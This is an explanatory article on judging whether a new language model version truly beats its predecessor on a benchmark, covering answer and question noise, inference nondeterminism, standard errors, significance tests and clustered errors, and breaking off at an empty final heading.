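# Has the new model improved? Comparing successive AI model versions on the same benchmark

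## What does it mean to test two model versions on the same questions?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer usually replaces it with a newer version after some months. The evidence that the newer version is better is usually its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. If the old version got 70% right and the new one gets 74%, the gap may reflect real progress or luck. A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts (answer noise), and a different set of equally hard questions might have favoured the old version (question noise). The same doubt applies to any comparison of this kind, such as one between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o.

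In these comparisons, a model version means one fixed, dated release, or snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. A product name is not specific enough, because a company can change the model behind it.

### Questions, attempts and pass rates

Language model benchmarks follow a method from machine learning in general. Builders divide their data in two, do whatever they like with the training part, and accept a ranking on the test part. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as the "one simple trick" the field depends on. For language models, the test part is typically a few hundred to a few thousand questions.

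*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 such benchmarks and splits each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. The task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts the model's answer as right only if it equals the stored answer.

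Exact matching is by far the most common way to grade, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used it for at least some questions. It suits multiple-choice letters and numbers, but longer answers need a more flexible method, so 17.1% of the benchmarks used a second language model as a judge and 13.0% used human raters (many benchmarks mix methods, so the shares overlap). When comparing versions, keeping the same grader matters more than which grader is chosen. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, says that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, or they end up comparing graders. It is less strict about prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do may reasonably prompt each one differently.

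An attempt is one answer by one model version to one question. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks correct, which is the same as the average mark when a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Most published scores are based on a single attempt per question, and the pass rate is then called pass@1.

The main reason to give a new version the old questions is that a score means little on its own. A pass rate of 70% could be excellent on one set of questions and dismal on another, so if the two versions took different tests, nobody could tell whether a difference in their scores came from the models or the tests. Reusing the set removes that problem and lets a developer compare several generations at once. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), for instance, used the same 428 items to compare six of Google's Gemini models,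 from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. But questions that have been public for years can end up in training data, and once models get nearly everything right, a better one can't score much higher.

Developers and researchers often interpret the scores crudely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which companies print the top score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Researchers who build benchmarks are not much more careful. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

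### Four things "it improved" can mean

Someone who looks at 70% and 74% and concludes that the new version improved could be making any of four claims:

1. The new version scored higher in this run, meaning this one pass through the questions.
2. It would score higher on these same questions, averaged over many runs.
3. It would score higher on fresh questions of the same kind.
4. It is more able at the skill that the questions stand for.

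Each needs more evidence than the one before.

Claim 1 is about the recorded scores, so anyone with the two counts can check it, provided that the grader treated both versions alike. It holds even if the higher score was due to luck.

Claim 2 is about each version's average score over many runs of the whole test. In a single run, a version can score above that average because it happens to answer correctly a few questions it usually gets wrong. To support claim 2, an evaluator has to run the test several times or at least estimate how far a single run's score can differ from the average.

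Claim 3 is usually the one people care about, since hardly anyone needs a model for the particular questions in a benchmark. For this claim, the choice of questions becomes a source of luck. Miller imagines that the questions were drawn at random from an endless pool of similar ones, and asks how the model would do on the entire pool. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes the aim as measuring skill independently of the "luck of the draw".

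Claims 2 and 3 correspond to a formal distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions like them. The study tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the uncertainty was larger for generalized accuracy because it also had to cover the choice of questions. According to *New Report*, the summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published alongside the study, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, there is good support for claim 2 but not for claim 3.

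The endless pool of questions is a simplifying assumption, since few benchmark builders draw their questions at random. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of the benchmarks they examined, while 12.3% took all their questions from whatever datasets were easy to get. They give the example of questions reused from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score would not predict performance on the same sort of problem with larger numbers. For a benchmark built from AIME, questions "of the same kind" therefore include new AIME questions but not the arithmetic in an engineer's spreadsheet.

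Claim 4 is about more than the pool of questions. It depends on whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. This is called construct validity, a term from psychological testing, and adding questions or runs does not establish it. For example, some benchmarks require answers in a rigid format. A new version that is only better at following the format will score higher on a reasoning test, even with fresh questions, without reasoning any better. A model may also remember questions from its training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) draws a comparison with human exams, whose designers assume that candidates have not seen the questions; a model that saw the benchmark during training is more like a student who received the exam in advance. Some benchmark builders decline to make claim 4. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School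 Science* (2026) presents its scores as evidence of observed performance, not of underlying competence.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value

Statistics can help with claims 2 and 3, and a coin is enough to explain the vocabulary. Suppose that someone wants to know how often a certain coin lands heads, and flips it 100 times. The coin has some true long-run share of heads. The 100 flips give only a measured share. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial from a machine-learning conference, models a language model answering questions in much this way, with "correct" in place of "heads". (This is a simplification, since some questions are harder than others.)

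The standard error is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads is typically about five away from 50, so the standard error of the share of heads is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 flips, it would be about half a point. The difference between two measurements also has a standard error. If two people each flip a fair coin 100 times, the difference between their shares of heads has a standard error of about 7 points, because chance affects both shares.

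Now suppose the coin gives 58 heads. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the measured value plus or minus two standard errors, which here runs from about 48% to 68%. The 95% means that if many people each flipped a coin 100 times and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this does not mean any single interval has a 95% chance of containing the true share.

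To calculate a p-value, we assume that the coin is fair and work out how often 100 flips would give a result at least as lopsided as 58 heads, in either direction. This would happen about 13% of the time. For 61 heads, the figure is about 3.5%. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so 61 heads would qualify and 58 would not. The statistician Ronald Fisher at first proposed a level like 5% only as a sign that a result deserved further attention, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). For two model versions, the p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the versions were equally good.

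Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found widespread errors in how every group interpreted p-values. The most tempting error is to read a p-value of 3.5% as a 3.5% chance that the coin is fair. Getting 61 heads gives the same p-value whether the coin came from a shop till or a magician's pocket, but anyone would be more suspicious of the magician's coin. Similarly, a p-value of 0.04 for a new model version does not make it 96% certain that the version is better.

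A result that misses significance also does not show that two versions are equal. The 58 heads are compatible with a fair coin, but also with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. With a small test, we often cannot tell such possibilities apart.

Significance doesn't measure the size of a difference either. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) note in the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Miller gives an invented example in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on a benchmark of 5,000 questions and trails it by 3.1 points on a benchmark of 164. Only the smaller difference, on the larger benchmark, is significant.

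A p-value depends on the assumption that the two versions are equally good, but also on every other assumption behind the calculation. If a tester gave the new version a better prompt, or ran the test five times and reported the best result, the p-value might be small even though the versions were equally good.

### An example: 140 against 148

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 200 questions. The older model version gets 140 of them right, a pass rate of 70%. The newer version gets 148 right, or 74%. Both get one attempt at each question, with the same prompts, settings and answer key.

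The model has improved in the sense of claim 1, by eight questions, or 4 percentage points. Whether it has improved in any of the other senses depends on facts that the two totals don't show, starting with how much the scores of 140 and 148 would change if the developer reran the test on both versions or used a different 200 questions.

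## Why can a score change when the model has not?

If the developer gave the older version the same 200 questions again, it would probably not get exactly 140 of them right. The score can change even if nobody has changed the model, because of how language models write and how computers run them.

### How one model gives two answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The software usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If "know" has a probability of 50% and "have" 44%, about half of all attempts will continue with "know".

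The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At 0.5, for example, the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

One different token can change everything after it, because the model generates each token from all the text so far. On a mathematics problem, one attempt may start by setting up an equation and another by trying out numbers, and only one of them may reach the right answer. So a model version has a long-run pass rate on each question, and only the questions it sometimes gets right add answer noise. Suppose that the older version always gets 120 of the 200 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. It will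 average 140 correct answers, but a typical run will score about three above or below that.

### What still varies at temperature zero

A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0, which in theory leaves nothing to chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which researchers at the company sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

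The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that rounds to three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010. A model does a huge number of additions for every token, and changing their order slightly shifts the final probabilities.

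This usually doesn't matter because the top token is far enough ahead, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same model answered the same question twice at temperature 0. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the text continued differently.

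Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change in the order of additions between identical requests to batching, an explanation that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also adopts. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. A person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the lab's researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new version was slower, and in a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Another common explanation is that graphics chips (GPUs) do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

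These effects can be large enough to move benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One test was AIME'24, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. With numbers stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's score had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 9 points across the 12 combinations. The standard deviation was under 2 points for the two models that do not write out long reasoning first. Reasoning models write longer texts, which have more places where two tokens can nearly tie. The 32-bit format FP32 removed almost all of the variation on AIME'24, but it doubles the memory and time required. People who use a model over the internet usually can't choose the number format or the hardware.

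Mixture-of-experts models may magnify such small differences. In these models, a component called the router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". If two experts are almost tied, a tiny numerical change can swap one for the other, which changes the calculation by much more than a rounding error. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that the standard kind of router is sensitive to small, meaningless noise. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports that the experts selected by a Qwen model's router with and without noise added to the input overlapped by only about half on average. Researchers added the noise deliberately in both cases, so the results don't show how often routing magnifies ordinary rounding errors. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers became identical once the arithmetic was consistent,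 so its router added no randomness of its own.

### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Software called a harness connects the model to the tools. A task can take dozens of steps, which gives small differences more time to grow. The tools can also add randomness, for instance when a command takes longer than usual.

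Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They tested three open models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same set-up were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. If a developer reports a gain of two or three points from one run of each version, the new version may be no better than the old one.

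Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 show how such gaps arise. Both had to change a class called Paginator in Django, a popular web framework, and both began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

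*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal, so evaluators need to measure the variation in their own tests. The variation differs even among recent models from one company. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and change web applications, researchers ran several models three times each. The grades of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had a standard deviation of about 0.025 between runs, far more than the 0.001 difference between the two models. For Fable 5, the standard deviation was only 0.004. Three runs give only a rough estimate of these standard deviations.

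In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) got a much more precise estimate by giving agents the same task repeatedly. The task was to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran three agents 52 times each on a smaller model and on a larger one from the same family. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, and with so many runs there was little doubt that the gain was real. But the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of a single run, about 0.0104. Someone who ran each model once would have found the smaller one ahead 28% of the time, so answer noise can hide real progress as well as make it look as if there was progress when there was none.

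### Question noise and the law of total variance

Even if a model always gives the same answers, its score depends on which questions are drawn, which is called question noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models answer the same way every time, so rerunning the test will always show B ahead by two. But if A has a 50% chance of being right on a randomly drawn question, its score on another set of 100 will typically differ from 50 by about five, so a different set could easily have put A ahead.

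Statisticians describe both kinds of noise in terms of variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. (The standard deviation is its square root.) The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = variance of question-level averages + average variance within questions

Miller writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the version's long-run pass rate on that question, and εᵢ is the luck of the particular attempt, with variance σᵢ². The law then becomes

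Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]

where E means the average over all questions of this kind. Var(x) is the question noise. It is zero if the version has the same pass rate on every question, since it then makes no difference which questions are in the test. E[σᵢ²] is the answer noise, and it is zero if the version always answers the same way.

To see how large each part can be, take Miller's example of a benchmark whose difficulty is spread uniformly. The version's pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with as many questions near 10% as near 50% or 90%. The mean pass rate is 1/2, so the question noise is

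Var(x) = ∫₀¹ (x − 1/2)² dx = 1/12

On a question with pass rate x, an attempt scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of x(1 − x). This is 1/4 for a question with an even chance, 0.09 for one with a pass rate of 90%, and zero for one that the version always gets right. The average over all questions is

E[σᵢ²] = ∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

The total is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, and two thirds of it is answer noise. Averaging several attempts at each question would reduce the 1/6 but not the 1/12. An evaluator needs more questions to reduce the effect of question noise on the score.

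### Why not set the temperature to zero?

Miller advises against turning off random picks, even if they cause most of the answer noise. The uniform example shows why. Suppose that each question is true-or-false and the model answers with one token. At temperature 0, the model always gives the likelier answer, so it always gets a question right if its pass rate at temperature 1 was 60%, and always gets it wrong if its pass rate was 40%.

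The answer noise is now zero, but half of the questions have a pass rate of 1 and the other half a pass rate of 0, so the variance between questions has risen from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, the same as for single attempts at temperature 1, but repeated attempts can no longer reduce it. At temperature 1, they could have brought it down almost to 1/12, so the lowest achievable variance has tripled.

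The score itself can shift too. Suppose the pass rates are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. The average at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature 0, the model always passes the questions with pass rates above 1/2 and always fails the rest. Three quarters of the questions are above 1/2, so the score rises to 3/4. The variance between questions rises from 1/27 to 3/16, about a fivefold increase.

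In real models, temperature can affect both the noise and the score. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the noise was question noise at 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, but the total stayed about the same. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another scored about the same at both of its settings. If two model versions react differently to temperature 0, the gap between their scores there may not match the gap at the settings people normally use.

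Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove the answer noise. In every set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the developer's recommended temperature. The runs still diverged, but a little later. For one agent, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

Some evaluators instead fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random picks. This doesn't shift the expected score, but according to Wang it works only on exactly the same model. A new version assigns different probabilities, so the same seed leads to different text, and chance can still affect the two versions' scores differently.

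Temperature 0 makes sense if people will use the model at that setting. Otherwise, it is better to keep the normal setting and average the score over several attempts.

### Does question noise count if both versions took the same test?

Researchers disagree about whether error bars should include question noise. Some benchmark builders run each model several times and calculate error bars from the differences between runs. Wang calls this incorrect for Terminal-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents. Every run uses the same tasks, so the differences between runs don't include question noise, which is a problem for anyone using the benchmark to judge an underlying ability.

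Wang accepts part of the opposing case. Sometimes the questions themselves are what matters, and then answer noise is the only kind of noise that counts. In some places, the authorities publish all the questions of the driving theory test, and a candidate needs to know only those. If a model solves a famous open problem in mathematics, the sample size of one is no objection. A company might also have a fixed list of jobs for a model to do every week.

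If the aim is to judge a skill, an error bar that includes question noise is better than one that covers only reruns, because leaving question noise out amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is a worse guess. But the exact width of the wider error bar should not be taken too seriously. Few benchmark builders draw their questions at random, so the wider bar describes a draw that never took place, whereas anyone can repeat a rerun.

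When both versions take the same test, an easy set of questions helps both, so question noise cancels to the extent that they find the same questions hard. Wang compared two models in training that had started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, the question noise in the gap between their scores was only about a sixth of the answer noise (measured as standard errors), so error bars from reruns would have been nearly right. In Wang's true-or-false example, by contrast, A and B succeed on unrelated questions, and the noise doesn't cancel at all. An evaluator can't know in advance which of these cases a new comparison will more closely resemble.

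Wang also considers whether a few very hard tasks are enough, since nobody can solve them by guessing. They are enough to make the first surprising success informative. But once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, the scores are as noisy as those on any other small benchmark.

Error bars therefore need to include only answer noise for claim 2 (the same questions), but must also include question noise for claim 3 (fresh questions). Claim 3 is usually the one that matters, so Wang's criticism applies to most published error bars that come only from reruns. Bjarnason and colleagues also treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so the ranges they report are evidence about claim 2.

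Even an error bar that includes question noise covers only questions of the same kind. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their flight-delay programs on a million flights from 2006, enough that the choice of flights hardly mattered. When they scored the same programs on flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the original code, and the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 of the standard deviation between runs. The 2007 flights came from a different population, and no calculation from the 2006 flights alone could have predicted the drop.

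### A Sober Look: nine models and 30 questions

In 2025, many research groups reported that extra training had made small models better at mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked how much such results depended on luck. They first ran each of nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks using 20 different seeds. One of the benchmarks, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

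The paper gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions cannot exceed about 9 points if the attempts are independent. In the paper's main table, most standard deviations are between 3 and 8 points on AIME'24 and below 2 on MATH500, which has 500 questions.

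Hardware also affected the scores. When the researchers ran the same models on five computer clusters, one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points, even though each score was an average over several seeds. Some of that variation may still be due to the seeds, since an average of ten runs can easily be off by a point or two.

They then retested a larger group of models under uniform conditions. Developers had made several of these models by training the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table shows each model's average score and standard deviation over ten runs on AIME'24 and on the 30 problems of the following year's competition.

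| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (base) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. In the retest, the models led the base model by 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the improvements from the recent methods all fall within the base model's variation between runs. Someone who ran the base model once and got an unusually low score could have seen a gain like any of these by running it again, without any extra training.

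Some of the gains may still be real, because an average of ten runs is much steadier than a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors if we count only answer noise, so the model probably is better on those 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless count it among the models without a significant improvement. Its lead of only 1.7 points on the newer AIME'25 problems supports their caution. For STILL-3, there is some evidence for claim 2 and very little for claim 3. The researchers interpret such shrinking leads as overfitting, meaning that training had suited the models to the older problems in particular. With 30 questions in each test, question noise could also explain part of the shrinkage.

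DeepScaleR's lead was nearly the same on the older problems (8.3 points) and the newer ones (8.0 points). The gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger model, also persisted on the newer problems. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, while the model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%. Both gains are more than 18 points, which is several times the standard deviation of a single run.

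## How large a gap can chance alone produce?

Developers often publish only the total scores of the old and new versions. From these totals alone, such as 140 and 148 correct answers out of 200, we can estimate how large a gap chance tends to produce.

### From two totals to a p-value

Each question gets a mark of 1 or 0. If a version passes a share p of all questions of this kind, a single mark has a variance of p(1 − p), whatever the mix of question noise and answer noise. Averaging n marks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is its square root:

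SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know the true pass rate p, so they use the measured one. This gives a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/200), or 3.2 percentage points, for the older version and 3.1 points for the newer one.

The formula covers both kinds of noise, so it suits claim 3 (fresh questions) but overestimates the noise for claim 2 (the same questions). For example, the older version imagined earlier, with an even chance on each of 40 questions, typically scores about three questions above or below its average from run to run. That is 1.6 points, or half the standard error the formula gives.

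Chance affects both scores, and the two errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel. The standard error of the gap is therefore larger than either one but smaller than their sum:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the difference between the two versions is 4.5 points. Miller calls this calculation the unpaired analysis, and it works even if the versions answered different random selections of questions. If they answered the same questions, the true standard error is usually smaller, but calculating it requires both versions' results on each question, not just their totals.

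Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 4/4.5 = 0.89. A gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this one is far from significant. The p-value is about 0.37, which means that two equally good versions would score at least 4 points apart in about 37% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 4 ± 8.8, or about −5 to +13 points, so the two totals are compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

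This formula applies only to marks of 0 and 1. When graders give partial credit, the marks usually vary less than p(1 − p) implies, so evaluators should calculate the variance from the marks themselves. Miller points out that Meta used the 0-or-1 formula throughout its Llama 3 report, which made some intervals too wide.

### The gap needed for significance

The table shows how many points two versions' scores must differ by for the gap to be significant, if each version attempts each question once. The columns give the average of the two pass rates, p, and each entry is 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions.

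| Questions | A benchmark of this size | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME (one year's problems) | 25.3 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| 164 | HumanEval (Python programming) | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 198 | GPQA-Diamond | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | MATH | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The 70% column also applies to pass rates of 30%, and the 90% column to 10%. Halving the gap that chance can produce takes four times as many questions. The newer version answered 148 of 200 questions correctly, but it would have needed 158 to be significantly ahead of the older version's 140. For their 4-point gap to be significant, the benchmark would need almost 1,000 questions.

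OpenThinker scored 18 points higher than its base model on the 30 problems of AIME'24, but even that gain would not have been statistically significant if each score had come from a single run.

These are the measured gaps needed for statistical significance. A real improvement of exactly that size would still fail to reach significance about half the time, so the test's statistical power would be only about 50%. The entries for 30 questions are rough because the formula is unreliable on such small tests.

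### Overlapping error bars

Charts often show each score with its 95% confidence interval, but overlap between two intervals is not enough reason to dismiss a gap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes reading overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that does not show whether chance alone could have produced the gap.

Suppose two versions score 70% and 75% on 1,000 questions. Their 95% confidence intervals, 67.2% to 72.8% and 72.3% to 77.7%, overlap. But the 5-point gap is still statistically significant, because its standard error is 2.0 points, which gives a z of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.012.

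The 95% intervals extend 2.8 and 2.7 points from the scores, so they separate only if the gap is more than 5.5 points. But the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds √(2.8² + 2.7²), or 3.9 points, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. Waiting for the intervals to separate amounts to requiring a p-value below about 0.6%. A gap is therefore significant if the two intervals don't overlap, but it can also be significant when they do.

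People can also make the opposite mistake, treating a gap as significant when it isn't, by checking whether the new score falls outside the old version's interval. This check ignores the noise in the new score. A new score of 73% would be just above the interval's upper limit of 72.8%, but the p-value for that 3-point gap is about 0.14. Error bars that show one standard error instead of a 95% interval can lead to the same mistake, since they may be clearly apart when the gap is not significant.

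### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, so that for a version with a given overall pass rate, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. Many benchmarks violate this assumption. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a version that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a problem that is hard in German is probably hard in Thai.

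If a version always got either all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, the test would contain only as many independent questions as passages. Real benchmarks are somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that measures how far each group's scores move together:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

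The sum runs over all pairs of different questions within the same group, counting each pair in both orders. Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores and s̄ is the average over the whole test. If both scores are above average or both are below, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the usual standard error.

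Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision. This is the actual number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Worth in independent questions |
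|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Correcting for questions that share a passage barely changes the standard error on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. On DROP, which has about 16, the usual formula gives a standard error only a third as large as it should be. Miller suspects that the Llama 3 report's confidence intervals for reading tests are too narrow because they lack this correction.

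Clustering the standard errors can change whether a gap is statistically significant. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. The p-value for that gap would be about 0.02 if the 2,500 questions were independent, but it is about 0.22 with clustered standard errors of 1.6 and 1.5 points.

For groups of equal size, survey research has a shortcut called the design effect. Grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Suppose the developer's 200 questions came from 40 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3 for both versions. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 questions are worth about 91 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap rises from 4.5 to 6.7 points.

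*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much grouping matters on real benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, each word problem has many variants that share a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and calculated a small model's pass rate. The standard deviation of the pass rate was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the draw had ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but it contained the true pass rate in 99% of the draws from 100 templates and only 51% of those from ten.

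Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical coding system, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results. Even so, a sample of 40 tasks from only two projects was about as informative as 26 random tasks.

Clustered standard errors need many groups to work well. Qiu also tested intervals from a closely related method, which repeatedly resamples whole groups from the test results. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, because results from a single project contain no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from separate data and widens the usual interval accordingly. The separate data were the same model's answers to other problems for GSM-Symbolic, and other systems' earlier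 results for SWE-bench Verified. On the concentrated samples, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

Repeated attempts at one question also form a group, so ten attempts at each of 200 questions give less information than one attempt at each of 2,000. If the pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct standard error is 2.2 points, but treating the attempts as 2,000 separate questions gives 1.1. The understatement can be much larger. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models play strategic games, many trials shared the same game and prompt. Intervals that allowed for this were typically about four times as wide as those that treated the trials as independent.

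### Small tests and scores near 0% or 100%

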